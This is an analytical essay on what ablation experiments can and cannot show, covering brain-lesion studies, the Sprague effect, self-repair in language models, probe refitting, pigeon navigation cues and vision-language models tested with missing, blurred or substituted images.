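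The functional units did worse because each unit in this network needs signals from its neighbours to reach and hold the right value. Most of a living thing's units are visual, so destroying those deprives its few functional units of most of these signals. A patient with purely visual damage could lose non-visual knowledge of animals in the same way.

The network shows that the locality assumption can fail, but not that it fails in these patients. The twenty items were random patterns, and the result depends on the link between living things and visual features. But the same result appeared in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

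### What the replies disputed

Few of the replies defended the locality assumption outright. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, separated two ideas that Farah had linked: modularity, which concerns whether components are sealed off from one another while they work, and locality, which concerns whether the surviving components change after damage. Parallel distributed processing models the mind as a network of simple units.

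The living-things network shows why it matters whether we describe a unit by its rule or by its contribution to the task. After the damage, each surviving unit still combines its incoming signals by the same rule, but its contribution changes because the signals have changed. Lesion studies measure contributions to a task, so they can mislead even if every surviving part follows its old rule.

Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, complained that Farah had not treated the issues rigorously enough for anyone to evaluate her claims, though they did not disagree with her. They asked exactly how her models violated locality and information encapsulation. *Local representations without the locality assumption* accepted Farah's criticism of the assumption but not the kind of network she proposed instead. One can drop the assumption and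 still believe that the brain represents particular things in particular places, and according to this reply many neuropsychologists already had.

In another reply, *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, Crusio (1997) supported her with anatomy. He pointed out that the hippocampus looks like a separate module but exchanges signals with the neighbouring entorhinal cortex in both directions. Each modulates the other's activity, so we must expect damage to one to change how the other functions. He suggested avoiding lesions by correlating natural differences between healthy brains with differences in behaviour. This method studies intact systems, but the experimenter no longer controls what varies. Crusio noted that it works only if variation in one structure is independent of variation in another.

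Farah (1997), in *More interactions on the interactive brain*, replied that people had misread her claim that modularity does not always hold as a claim that it never holds. Some had also confused *locality* with *localisation*, the idea that functions have particular places in the brain. She still thought her actual claim posed a problem that neither new methods nor armchair reasoning would remove. This seems right, because a clinician who knows that the modularity assumption sometimes fails still has to find out whether it fails for a particular patient.

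### When a second lesion restores what the first impaired

The living-things network sometimes performed better with more damage. When its builders cut 80% of the connections from the name units to the visual units, the network identified 66% of non-living things from their names, but when they cut all of these connections, it identified 80%. They attributed this to noise from the surviving connections, which made it harder for the functional units to fill in the rest of the pattern.

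In 1966, James Sprague found that removing large areas of visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain left the animal unable to attend to things on the opposite side of its visual field. Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function*, describe this deficit as severe and permanent. But the cat recovered if Sprague then damaged a second area, the superior colliculi, which are a pair of midbrain structures that help direct the eyes and head. He either removed the colliculus opposite the damaged cortex or cut the fibres connecting the two.

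One explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other. If the cat loses its left visual cortex, the left colliculus, which directs attention to the right, receives less input, and the right colliculus suppresses it. Removing the right colliculus or cutting the link between the two ends this inhibition, and the left colliculus can work again. Ciaramitaro, Todd and Rosenquist give this explanation in the title of their 1997 paper, *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli*, though the details of the mechanism are still partly unclear.

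The Sprague effect complicates the simplest rule of lesion research, that a behaviour needs a region if losing the region abolishes the behaviour. After the first operation, we would conclude that the cat needs its left visual cortex to attend to the right. After the second, the cat attends to the right without it. The cortex was necessary only while the rest of the brain was intact. This kind of necessity depends on the rest of the brain as well as the region, and does not show that the region performs the function.

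The effect also undermines the premise, in Shallice's argument from crossed-over scores, that losing more of a resource never improves performance. The premise is reasonable for a resource such as memory capacity, but not true of brain tissue in general.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (1999), in *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference*, reproduced such effects in computer models and concluded that neither single nor double dissociations reliably show which structure performs which function. Their 2000 paper, *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the thalamus and the cortex. Every conventional rule they tried, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

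### Lesioning every part of a small network

Testing every part may not solve the problem. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked which video games it could still boot. They found transistors whose loss stopped only particular games, but called the results "grossly misleading" because a transistor performs a simple operation and is not specific to any game.

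Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, also tested the parts in combination. Their network played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen both its wiring and its connection strengths, and the resulting network had only 19 neurons, few enough to test thoroughly. Twelve input neurons received a compressed description of two successive frames, and six output neurons stood for the available actions. The network had learned a little. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, and its score fell to 175 when the researchers fed it noise and to 129 when they shuffled its connection strengths.

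Removing input neuron −1 or −9 did more harm than removing any other single neuron, while removing neuron 0 had almost no effect. When the researchers cut single connections instead, the most damaging cut was to a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, and it was disastrous. This was strange, since removing neuron 0 also removes that loop, along with the neuron's ten other connections.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron, −4, excites it, and the loop inhibits it. With the loop intact, neuron 0 stays quiet and the network can choose other actions. Without the loop, the signal from −4 makes neuron 0 so active that the network often does nothing and gets shot. If both connections are missing, neuron 0 has nothing to excite it and the network plays normally again:

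| Loop on neuron 0 | Input from neuron −4 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | plays normally |
| cut | intact | often does nothing |
| intact | cut | plays normally |
| cut | cut | plays normally |

This is a Sprague effect in a network whose connection strengths never changed. Competition between an excitatory and an inhibitory signal was enough to produce it, without recovery or learning.

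Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to summarise the effects of combined lesions. There are too many combinations to test them all, so they sampled 1,000 random orders for removing the parts. Neuron 0 now came out as the most important neuron, with its loop as the source of that importance. The connection from −4 to 0 received a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made little difference.

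We can see where these values come from by scoring normal play as 1 and the frozen state as 0, and considering only these two connections. The leave-one-out score of the loop is 1 − 0 = 1, and that of the input is 1 − 1 = 0. The same sum as for the two memos gives these Shapley values:

**loop = ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½**

**input from −4 = ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −½**

The input gets a negative value because adding it to a network without the loop causes the freeze. Single lesions don't reveal this because they never test the input with the loop missing. The negative value is also easy to misread. Fakhar and Hilgetag at one point describe neuron −4 as disrupting the intact system, but in the table the input does no harm when the loop is present. A Shapley value averages over many damaged networks, so it may not describe what a part does in the intact one.

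The researchers also measured how much the effect of each pair of connections differed from the sum of their separate effects. These two had the strongest positive interaction, and several other pairs showed paradoxical effects. The count of other pairs is less certain because it rests on only 100 random orders and an arbitrary cut-off. The Shapley values identified which connections to examine, but the researchers had to look at the neurons' activity during play to find out why the two interacted.

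They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the activities of all the neurons. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship. The agreement between the first two measures is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both come from single lesions and miss the same things.

Deleting text can produce the same pattern. Suppose a report gives the budget as 40, a footnote bars anyone from quoting the figure before the board approves it, and a later line records the approval. A model given the full report answers 40. If we delete the approval, the model declines to answer. If we delete the footnote as well, it answers 40 again. The approval was necessary given the rest of the report, but it did not supply the figure. The calculation above gives the same scores if we replace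 "loop" with "approval" and "input from −4" with "footnote".

### Self-repair in language models

When researchers ablate components of a language model, its performance often drops less than they expected. An early example is GPT-2 Small, which can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the name. When researchers ablated these, other heads, which they called backup name movers, partly compensated. Later work found similar behaviour between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect, and the general term for such compensation is *self-repair*.

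Several findings suggested that some of this repair came from reduced suppression elsewhere in the network. Callum McDougall and colleagues showed that one head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting, so it suppresses less when an ablation weakens that prediction. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found neurons in late layers that oppose an earlier head, and that oppose it less when it is ablated. But Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

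Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation removes what they were opposing. Earlier studies could not establish this because a deletion tests only one level of damage, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on when the signal disappears from a component that always responds in proportion to the signal.

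The researchers therefore varied the damage gradually. They asked four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The experimenters moved these neurons between the value they took on the original statement and the value they took on its partner. They called the position on this scale the dose, λ:

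**λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ**

The dose is 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the value the neuron is set to, m is the midpoint of its two natural values, and Δ is the partner value minus the original one. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. The original value, 6, has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the partner value, 2, has a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way to ablate it, gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0) / (−4) = −2. This pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement instead of leaving it neutral between true and false.

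At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They found that the contribution, E, roughly followed a straight line:

**E = own + γ × λ**

The term "own" is the contribution at a dose of zero, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 (invented numbers) contributes −2 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, so it opposes the correct verdict. It contributes +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at a dose of −1. The component follows the same rule at every dose, but someone who compared only the intact model with the ablated one would see its contribution change from negative to positive and might conclude that the damage had recruited a backup.

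Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Fifty-two were counterweights, and 16 were *relays*, which have positive slopes and weaken when the core does. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where predictions were typically off by about 9% of the range over which the component's contribution varied. Slope size also correlated with how closely a component's wiring matched the core's output, a match the researchers could calculate from the weights without running the model. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

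This is good evidence that much self-repair needs no emergency mechanism, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the response. The test doses lay between doses used for fitting, so other smooth curves might have predicted the responses about as well, and the linear fit fails beyond −1. The researchers also chose the 81 components because their output promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

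Counterweights still compensate, in the sense that they contribute more after the ablation than before, although they follow the same rule, as do the functional units in the living-things network. Anyone who infers a counterweight's normal role from the ablated model will therefore conclude the opposite of what it normally does.

In models with two core neurons, disturbing both moved the later components more than disturbing either alone and, at low doses, more than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron carries when they disturb only one. So ablating one neuron at a time can underestimate both the later components' response and the neurons' importance.

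### Ablated information that a new probe recovers

A model can also seem to compensate because the ablation failed to remove the intended information. Researchers often use a *probe* to look for information in a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read off a fact, such as how many brackets are still open in a piece of code. Researchers then delete the direction in the activations that the probe uses and test whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, they conclude that the model needed the information; otherwise, they conclude that it managed without it.

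*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) added a check by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, so the deletion had made the old probe fail without removing the information. For a transformer tracking the depth of nested brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, tracking whether a string contained an odd number of ones, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

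Suppose, for example, that a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy gives (0, y), from which a new probe can read the second. If the model was using the first copy, its performance collapses even though the second copy of y remains. If it was using the second, the deletion doesn't affect performance even though y may be essential, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

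Deleting a single direction reduced the accuracy of the bracket-tracking models by close to a third but barely affected the models tracking odd and even strings. Jiang then deleted one probe direction after another until no new linear probe could beat guessing. In two pretrained models, deleting all these directions removed information that had looked irrelevant, yet relative accuracy fell by 0.71 and 0.89. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03.

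The comparison with random directions matters because deleting enough directions of any kind eventually does damage. In the bracket task, damage began after about 32 were deleted. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so it would miss the same information if the model also stored it in a more complicated form.

If a model still performs well after a single-direction ablation, it may have been using a second copy of the fact all along rather than compensating for the damage. Deleting one memo while leaving another with the same figure creates the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to ablate the copies together. With internal ablation, a refitted probe can also test whether the fact is really gone, which is harder to check in documents.

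### Relearning, adjusting and switching cues

The word "compensation" covers at least three processes, and they raise different problems for input ablation.

*Relearning* changes the system over time. A patient who practises reading for months after a stroke may develop a method that healthy readers do not use. If damage occurs before learning, the whole system may develop differently, which makes the missing part's normal role even harder to infer. A model with frozen weights cannot relearn between runs, but an AI agent that saves notes might carry information into the next run unless the experimenter clears its memory.

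*Immediate internal adjustment* requires no learning. The Space Invaders network and the counterweights both show it in models with fixed weights. Input ablation can also trigger it, because changing the input changes the signals that every later component receives. If deleting a paragraph weakens a signal that a counterweight opposes, the opposition should weaken too, and the answer's probability will fall less than the lost signal alone would suggest. Ahmad and colleagues changed activations directly, so they did not test this case. But their doses from +1 to −1 run between values that the neurons take on real statements, which suggests that ordinary input changes can trigger the same response.

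*Switching to another cue* means using different evidence for the same task. It requires no new learning or special repair mechanism, as long as another source of the answer remains. Research on how pigeons find their way home provides a famous example.

In 1971 William Keeton, a biologist at Cornell University, reported experiments in which he attached small bar magnets to homing pigeons and released them away from their loft. Other pigeons carried brass bars, which are not magnetic. He recorded the direction in which each bird disappeared from view. For experienced birds, the results were broadly as follows:

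| | Brass bar | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | headed home | headed home |
| Overcast | headed home | often disoriented |

Keeton proposed that pigeons can use either the sun or the Earth's magnetic field as a compass. A bird with a magnet can rely on the sun on a sunny day, and a bird with a brass bar can rely on the magnetic field under cloud, so only a bird with neither cue gets lost. An experimenter who released birds only in sunshine would have found that magnets made no difference, and might have concluded that pigeons cannot sense magnetic fields.

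These results have the same structure as the two memos, so the table does not show which compass a bird with a brass bar uses on a sunny day, when both compasses are available.

One helpful form of substitution is to keep pigeons under artificial lighting that runs six hours ahead of or behind the real day. This shifts the birds' internal clocks, so they misjudge direction from the sun by roughly 90 degrees. When released in sunshine, they tend to set off in correspondingly wrong directions. Keeton found that these birds headed home normally under overcast skies. Experienced pigeons therefore give considerable weight to the sun when it conflicts with other cues. As with the memos, we need a further assumption to conclude that they also rely on it when the cues agree.

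The birds' experience also mattered. Keeton reported that magnets could disorient young pigeons on their first homing flight even in sunshine. The sun could have served as a substitute, but these birds apparently could not make full use of it. Animals and models cannot replace a lost cue with one they have not learned to use.

Later attempts to repeat the magnet result had mixed success. In 1974 Charles Walcott and Robert Green fitted pigeons with small coils that produced a magnetic field around the head. Under overcast skies, birds with the field in one direction tended to fly towards home, while those with the reversed field tended to fly away from it. This was better evidence for a magnetic compass than disorientation alone, because it tested a specific prediction about which way the birds would fly. But Keeton himself ran many more tests with bar magnets during the 1970s, which he had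 not published when he died. Bruce Moore analysed them in 1988 and found that they did not reproduce the clear effect of the original paper.

Keeton's table is therefore safer to use as an illustration of cue switching than as an established fact about pigeons. The failed replications are also hard to interpret. Birds that home under cloud while wearing magnets may have no magnetic compass, may have one that the magnets did not disrupt enough, or may have used another cue. Smell is one candidate, since Floriano Papi and colleagues in Italy reported in the early 1970s that pigeons with severed olfactory nerves homed poorly. If an animal can use a third cue, removing the other two together shows little about whether it normally relies on them.

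A model with frozen weights can still switch cues. If it has learned to use several kinds of evidence, it can use whatever remains in the shortened input on the next run. When the answer stays the same after a deletion, the experimenter cannot tell from that alone whether the model switched cues, adjusted internally or had never used the deleted item.

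## Vision-language models tested without the image

The simplest way to test whether a vision-language model uses an image is to leave the image out. But this removes only one possible source of the answer. The model may still answer correctly using the wording of the question, the answer options and what it learned in training.

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues sent 200 questions about images, without the images, to several leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call a *mirage*. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate, and GPT-5 wrote a report on a normal chest X-ray.

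### Six benchmarks without their images

They then tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. MMMU-Pro and Video-MMME cover academic subjects, Video-MME covers general video, VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine. The *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top.

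The mirage score does not correct for guessing. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images and 65.5% with them, which gives a score of 67%. The questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both figures lowers the score to 52%. The problem is worse on yes/no questions. A model that is right 75% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, even though it got no information from the text.

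Asadi and colleagues also report that, in every case, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but their own counts contain exceptions. For example, Gemini-3-Pro answered 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. Still, the text alone clearly provides a lot of information about the answers.

A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's answers can often be predicted from patterns in its text. It is weaker evidence about the vision-language models, which may not have learned those patterns, and it doesn't show how any of them answers when given the X-ray.

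The result also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They infer that a model which behaves as if it had an image uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. They may be right, but the new prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons, and may have made it more cautious. Either way, benchmark designers who look for questions answerable without the image by asking models to guess will probably miss some.

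### What an unchanged answer shows

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers to a type of question with and without images. If the answers do not meaningfully shift, they write, the model is "by definition, not grounding" its reasoning in the images.

Grounding can be defined as needing the image to answer, but then calling an answer ungrounded means only that the image was not necessary for it. A doctor who asks whether a diagnosis is grounded in an X-ray usually wants to know whether the model used the X-ray to reach it, and testing the model without the image does not establish that.

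Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the wording gives away the answer to 80 of them. Model S answers from the image when it has one and from the wording otherwise. Model T always answers those 80 questions from the wording and uses the image only for the other 20. Both get 100 right with images and 80 right without them, so both have a mirage score of 80%. But when the images were present, S took all 100 answers from them, while T took only 20. This is the same problem as in the example of the two memos, with the wording of the question as the second memo.

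Nothing in ordinary training guarantees that a model will resemble S or T. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images. The difference in their training loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) is:

**loss without images − loss with images = I(A; V | Q)**

The right-hand side is the information that the image V gives about the answer A to someone who already knows the question Q. If the question nearly determines the answer, this information is close to zero, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image.

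The same paper also suggests why a model that reads images could answer without them. The model's training examples never include a question with a missing image, so training doesn't determine how it responds to one. It may answer as if it had the most likely image for the question. If so, a model could read every image it is given and still give the same answer without the image whenever that image is typical.

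Another weakness of the proposed comparison is that it uses only the overall distribution of answers. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia. A model answers "yes" for exactly those X-rays when it has the images, and for a random half when it doesn't. The distribution of answers is the same in both runs, even though every answer in the first run was based on an X-ray. The experimenter has to compare the answers question by question to detect this reliance on the images.

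Removing the image is much more informative when the text cannot supply the answer. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), models trained on such a task scored zero when grey rectangles replaced the test images, so the images were necessary. By contrast, in *GroundBench*, Sattigeri (2026) asked models what a robot should do with an object, such as push or pull it. When the prompt named the relevant part, the name was enough to determine the action, and GPT-5 scored no lower without the image. This shows that the task did not need the image, but it does not show whether GPT-5 used the image when it was provided.

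A model's output can change when part of an image is masked, even if the image does not contain the answer. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, masked the region of an image that a question was about. The model's confidence in its answer fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 for a random mask of the same size. But the size of the fall did not help identify which questions could be answered from the image (AUROC 0.5004).

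Asadi and colleagues are mostly careful in their discussion. They do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid, and they acknowledge that they have not directly identified the mechanism behind mirages. Some coverage went further, such as NDTV's *AI May Be Guessing X-Ray Results, Not Reading Them*, which said that the models may not be looking at the images at all. But images added between 17 and 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM for the three models with published counts, which is evidence that those models do use them.

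In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for mirages inside models that did have the image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. This rule would label 80 of model S's answers mirage-like. Probes trained on the model's activations could predict the label, with up to 98% accuracy when they used the difference between the activations with and without the image. That accuracy is less impressive because the label also comes from comparing the runs with and without the image. Simple probes that used only the run with the image scored between 57% and 81% on closely matched examples. The researchers hypothesise that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it represents an image that isn't there.

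### B-Clean and lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It tests every model in a comparison without the images and removes each question that any of them answers correctly. When they applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, it removed 1,486 of the 2,000 questions (74.3%) in MedXpertQA-MM.

They describe the remaining questions as those that none of the models could answer without visual input. But a model can also get a question right by luck, and B-Clean gives each model only one try. With five options, a random guess is wrong with probability 0.8. Three independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so:

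**share removed by chance = 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488**

B-Clean would therefore remove about 49% of the questions even if the text gave nothing away. With ten models it would remove 89%.

This calculation assumes that the models guess independently, which is unlikely. They learned from similar data and may share habits, such as preferring the longest option. If all three always made the same guess, chance would remove only 20% of the questions. Shared habits therefore lower the chance baseline and make the observed 74.3% look more like the effect of leaks.

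The same reasoning applies to the accuracies that the models actually achieved without images, which were 43.9%, 49.2% and 37.9%:

| | Share removed if correct answers overlap as much as possible | Share removed if correct answers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Three random guessers | 20% | 49% |
| The three models at their measured accuracies | 49% | 82% |

The observed figure lies between the two in the bottom row, so the models' correct answers overlapped, but far from completely.

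We can roughly estimate how many questions were removed because of lucky guesses. Suppose all three models can work out the same 30% of answers from the text and guess independently on the rest. Each would score 44%, close to their real average. B-Clean would remove the 30% that leak and another 34% because of lucky guesses, for a total of 64%, so more than half of the removals would be mistakes. The real total was higher, which suggests that the models differ in what they can work out from the text. If so, luck explains a smaller share of the removals. Researchers would need repeated trials to measure that share.

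Cleaning also changes what the scores mean, because it keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. If a model can't make out the image and falls back on the same answer, it will be wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, where random guessing among five options would get 20%. A low score after cleaning reflects both poor vision and the removal of questions on which the model's fallback answer was right.

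The researchers also report that cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro by 41.1% to 39.1%, a difference of about ten questions out of 514. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from leading Gemini-2.5-Pro by eight points to trailing it by one, or about five questions out of 428. The loss of the eight-point lead is notable, but both new leads are too small for the new rankings to be reliable.

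Other papers reduce the role of luck. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows a model only the four options of a legal question, in eight random orders, and rejects the question only if the model picks the right option at least five times. A random guesser would do this 2.7% of the time. With three independent models, this rule would remove about 8% of questions by chance, compared with 58% if each model had a single try. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if the average score without the image, across many models, is at least two thirds. *HumanVQA* (2026) keeps every question and repeats its analysis for each model on the questions that this model missed without the image, so one model's lucky guess doesn't affect the others.

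### Image pairs with different answers

Even a perfect filter would find only the questions that need an image. An experimenter can test whether a model follows the image by changing it so that the right answer changes too. Zhou, Zhang and Wang did this with 197 pairs of images in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (June 2026). One pair shows an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and the question for both is how many legs the animal has.

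Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only six of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. A different wording of the question produced the same failure in 120 of 132 cases. Larger tests show a milder version of the problem. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models' accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on edited ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual count.

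Asking a model how many legs an ostrich has, when the image shows one with three, is a substitution test. Unlike removing the image, it can show that the model failed to follow visual evidence it was given. "Two" is a sensible output when there is no image, but it contradicts an image of a three-legged ostrich. The test does not show whether the answer for a normal ostrich came from memory or from the image, since the two agree. It also does not show whether the model failed to detect the third leg or detected it and answered "two" anyway.

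Zhou and colleagues examined the model's internal states to find out whether it had information about the extra leg. A vision-language model splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and updates an internal state for each token at every layer. It computes its answer from the final state of the last token. The researchers trained a probe at each of the 36 layers to read a number from that token's state. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the usual count, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 62.5%. So the model often does seem to have the information, although these figures may be somewhat too high because a probe at any of several layers could pass the test.

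A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the next step was to swap states between runs. The researchers ran the model on the normal image, replaced the last token's state at one layer with its state from the edited image, and let the run continue. They measured how far this moved the model's preference from the usual count towards the true one. The preference is a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible answers. Layers are numbered from 0 to 35:

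| Point at which they swapped the state | Average movement towards the true count |
|---|---|
| After layer 26 | 0.067 |
| Within layer 27, after its attention step | 0.227 |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After layer 35, the last | 0.301 |

The last figure is the whole effect of the edit, because the model computes its answer from that state. A swap after layer 26 transmits 22% of the effect, and a swap after layer 27 transmits 74%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the attention step, in which the token gathers information from other tokens.

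The swaps also show how weak the effect is. A movement of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by about 1.35. If the model gave two legs 20 times the probability of three for the normal ostrich, it would still give two legs about 15 times the probability of three for the edited one. The edit usually affects the model too little to change its answer, so a test that records only answers would miss the effect.

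Zhou and colleagues conclude that the evidence is available in the middle layers but influences the answer only late. The second claim is less certain because they swapped the state of one token and left the image tokens unchanged. After a swap at layer 20, the later layers could still read the normal ostrich from the image tokens and overwrite the swapped state. A small effect could therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the information at that layer or that it later replaces it with information from the original image. Swapping the image tokens as well would help distinguish these explanations.

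*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) also found that the information arrives late. In eleven open models, evidence about an object moves from the image tokens to the answer position in the second half of the network, through a small set of attention heads. This pathway was used whether or not the image conflicted with the model's priors, which supports the assumption behind substitution tests that a model processes conflicting and agreeing evidence in the same way. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the image with noise and restored the states of all the text tokens from a run with the real image. The model then answered between 82% and 96% of questions about natural images correctly, depending on the task, so these states carry most of the information needed to answer.

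### Progressive blur

Zhou and colleagues also tested three models on twelve benchmarks while blurring the images in seven steps, until the outlines of objects had disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. By that measure, 32.2% of answers were unchanged for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for the 7B version and 48.1% for LLaVA-7B. Comparing only the sharpest image with the most blurred one would have given higher figures of 49.2%, 45.2% and 57.6%, because some answers changed and later changed back.

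Requiring agreement at every step is meant to exclude coincidences. On a yes/no question, a random answer matches the original half the time, but seven independent random answers all match it only once in 128 times. However, a model's answers at different steps are not independent. A model that says "no" whenever it can't see anything will say "no" at every strong level of blur.

The most striking result comes from RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph. Under the strongest blur, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of these were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark rewards answers that do not respond to visual detail.

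A model that reads sharp images well and answers "no" whenever it has no usable image would come close to the published pattern, even though it used the image for every answer it gave when the image was sharp. If about half of the right answers are "no", about half of its answers will stay the same when it loses the image. Roughly 93% of those will be correct, and its overall accuracy will fall to about 50%. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models did answer "no" to every yes/no question about objects once the image was removed, which gave them an accuracy of 50%.

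Blurring can also change which evidence a model uses. *Believing Is Seeing* found that blur makes models rely less on the image and more on prior expectations. An answer to a blurred image may therefore come from memory even if the same answer to the sharp image did not. Blur can still show how much detail a correct answer requires, and answers that change under slight blur depended on fine detail.

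### Blank images and wrong images

An experimenter who wants to take away an image can send no image, a blank one, a scrambled one or a different one. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version with further training on medical images, using 400 medical questions:

| Image supplied | Original model | Model with further training |
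|---|---|---|
| Real | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Blank grey | 43.5% | 46.3% |
| Scrambled | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| None | 34.5% | 54.8% |

The real image raises both models' scores by about 13 points compared with a blank image. Compared with no image, it raises the original model's score by 22 points and the other's by only 4. Neither a blank image nor a missing one gives any information about the question, so the differences between those two rows reflect how each model reacts to an unusual input.

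Testing a model with the wrong image differs from removing the image, because the wrong image gives the model misleading content to use. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o was right 70.3% of the time without an image and 63.3% with an empty one, but only 26.6% with an unrelated one. With a drop that large, GPT-4o was almost certainly using the unrelated image. Yet Llama-4-Scout did better with an unrelated image (48.4%) than with none (39.1%). Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026), a wrong photograph produced the same score as no photograph, but six answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Across the 14 models in *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), corrupted images lowered scores by an average of about two points more than missing images did.

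The kind of unsuitable image matters too. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with unsuitable images and counted how often it answered as if the image supported the question. It did so for 73.9% of blank images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and 23.7% of images from a different field. They did not count replies that described what the wrong image showed, so these figures suggest that the model often uses an image when it has visible content. An experimenter who tested only blank images might have concluded that the model rarely uses images.

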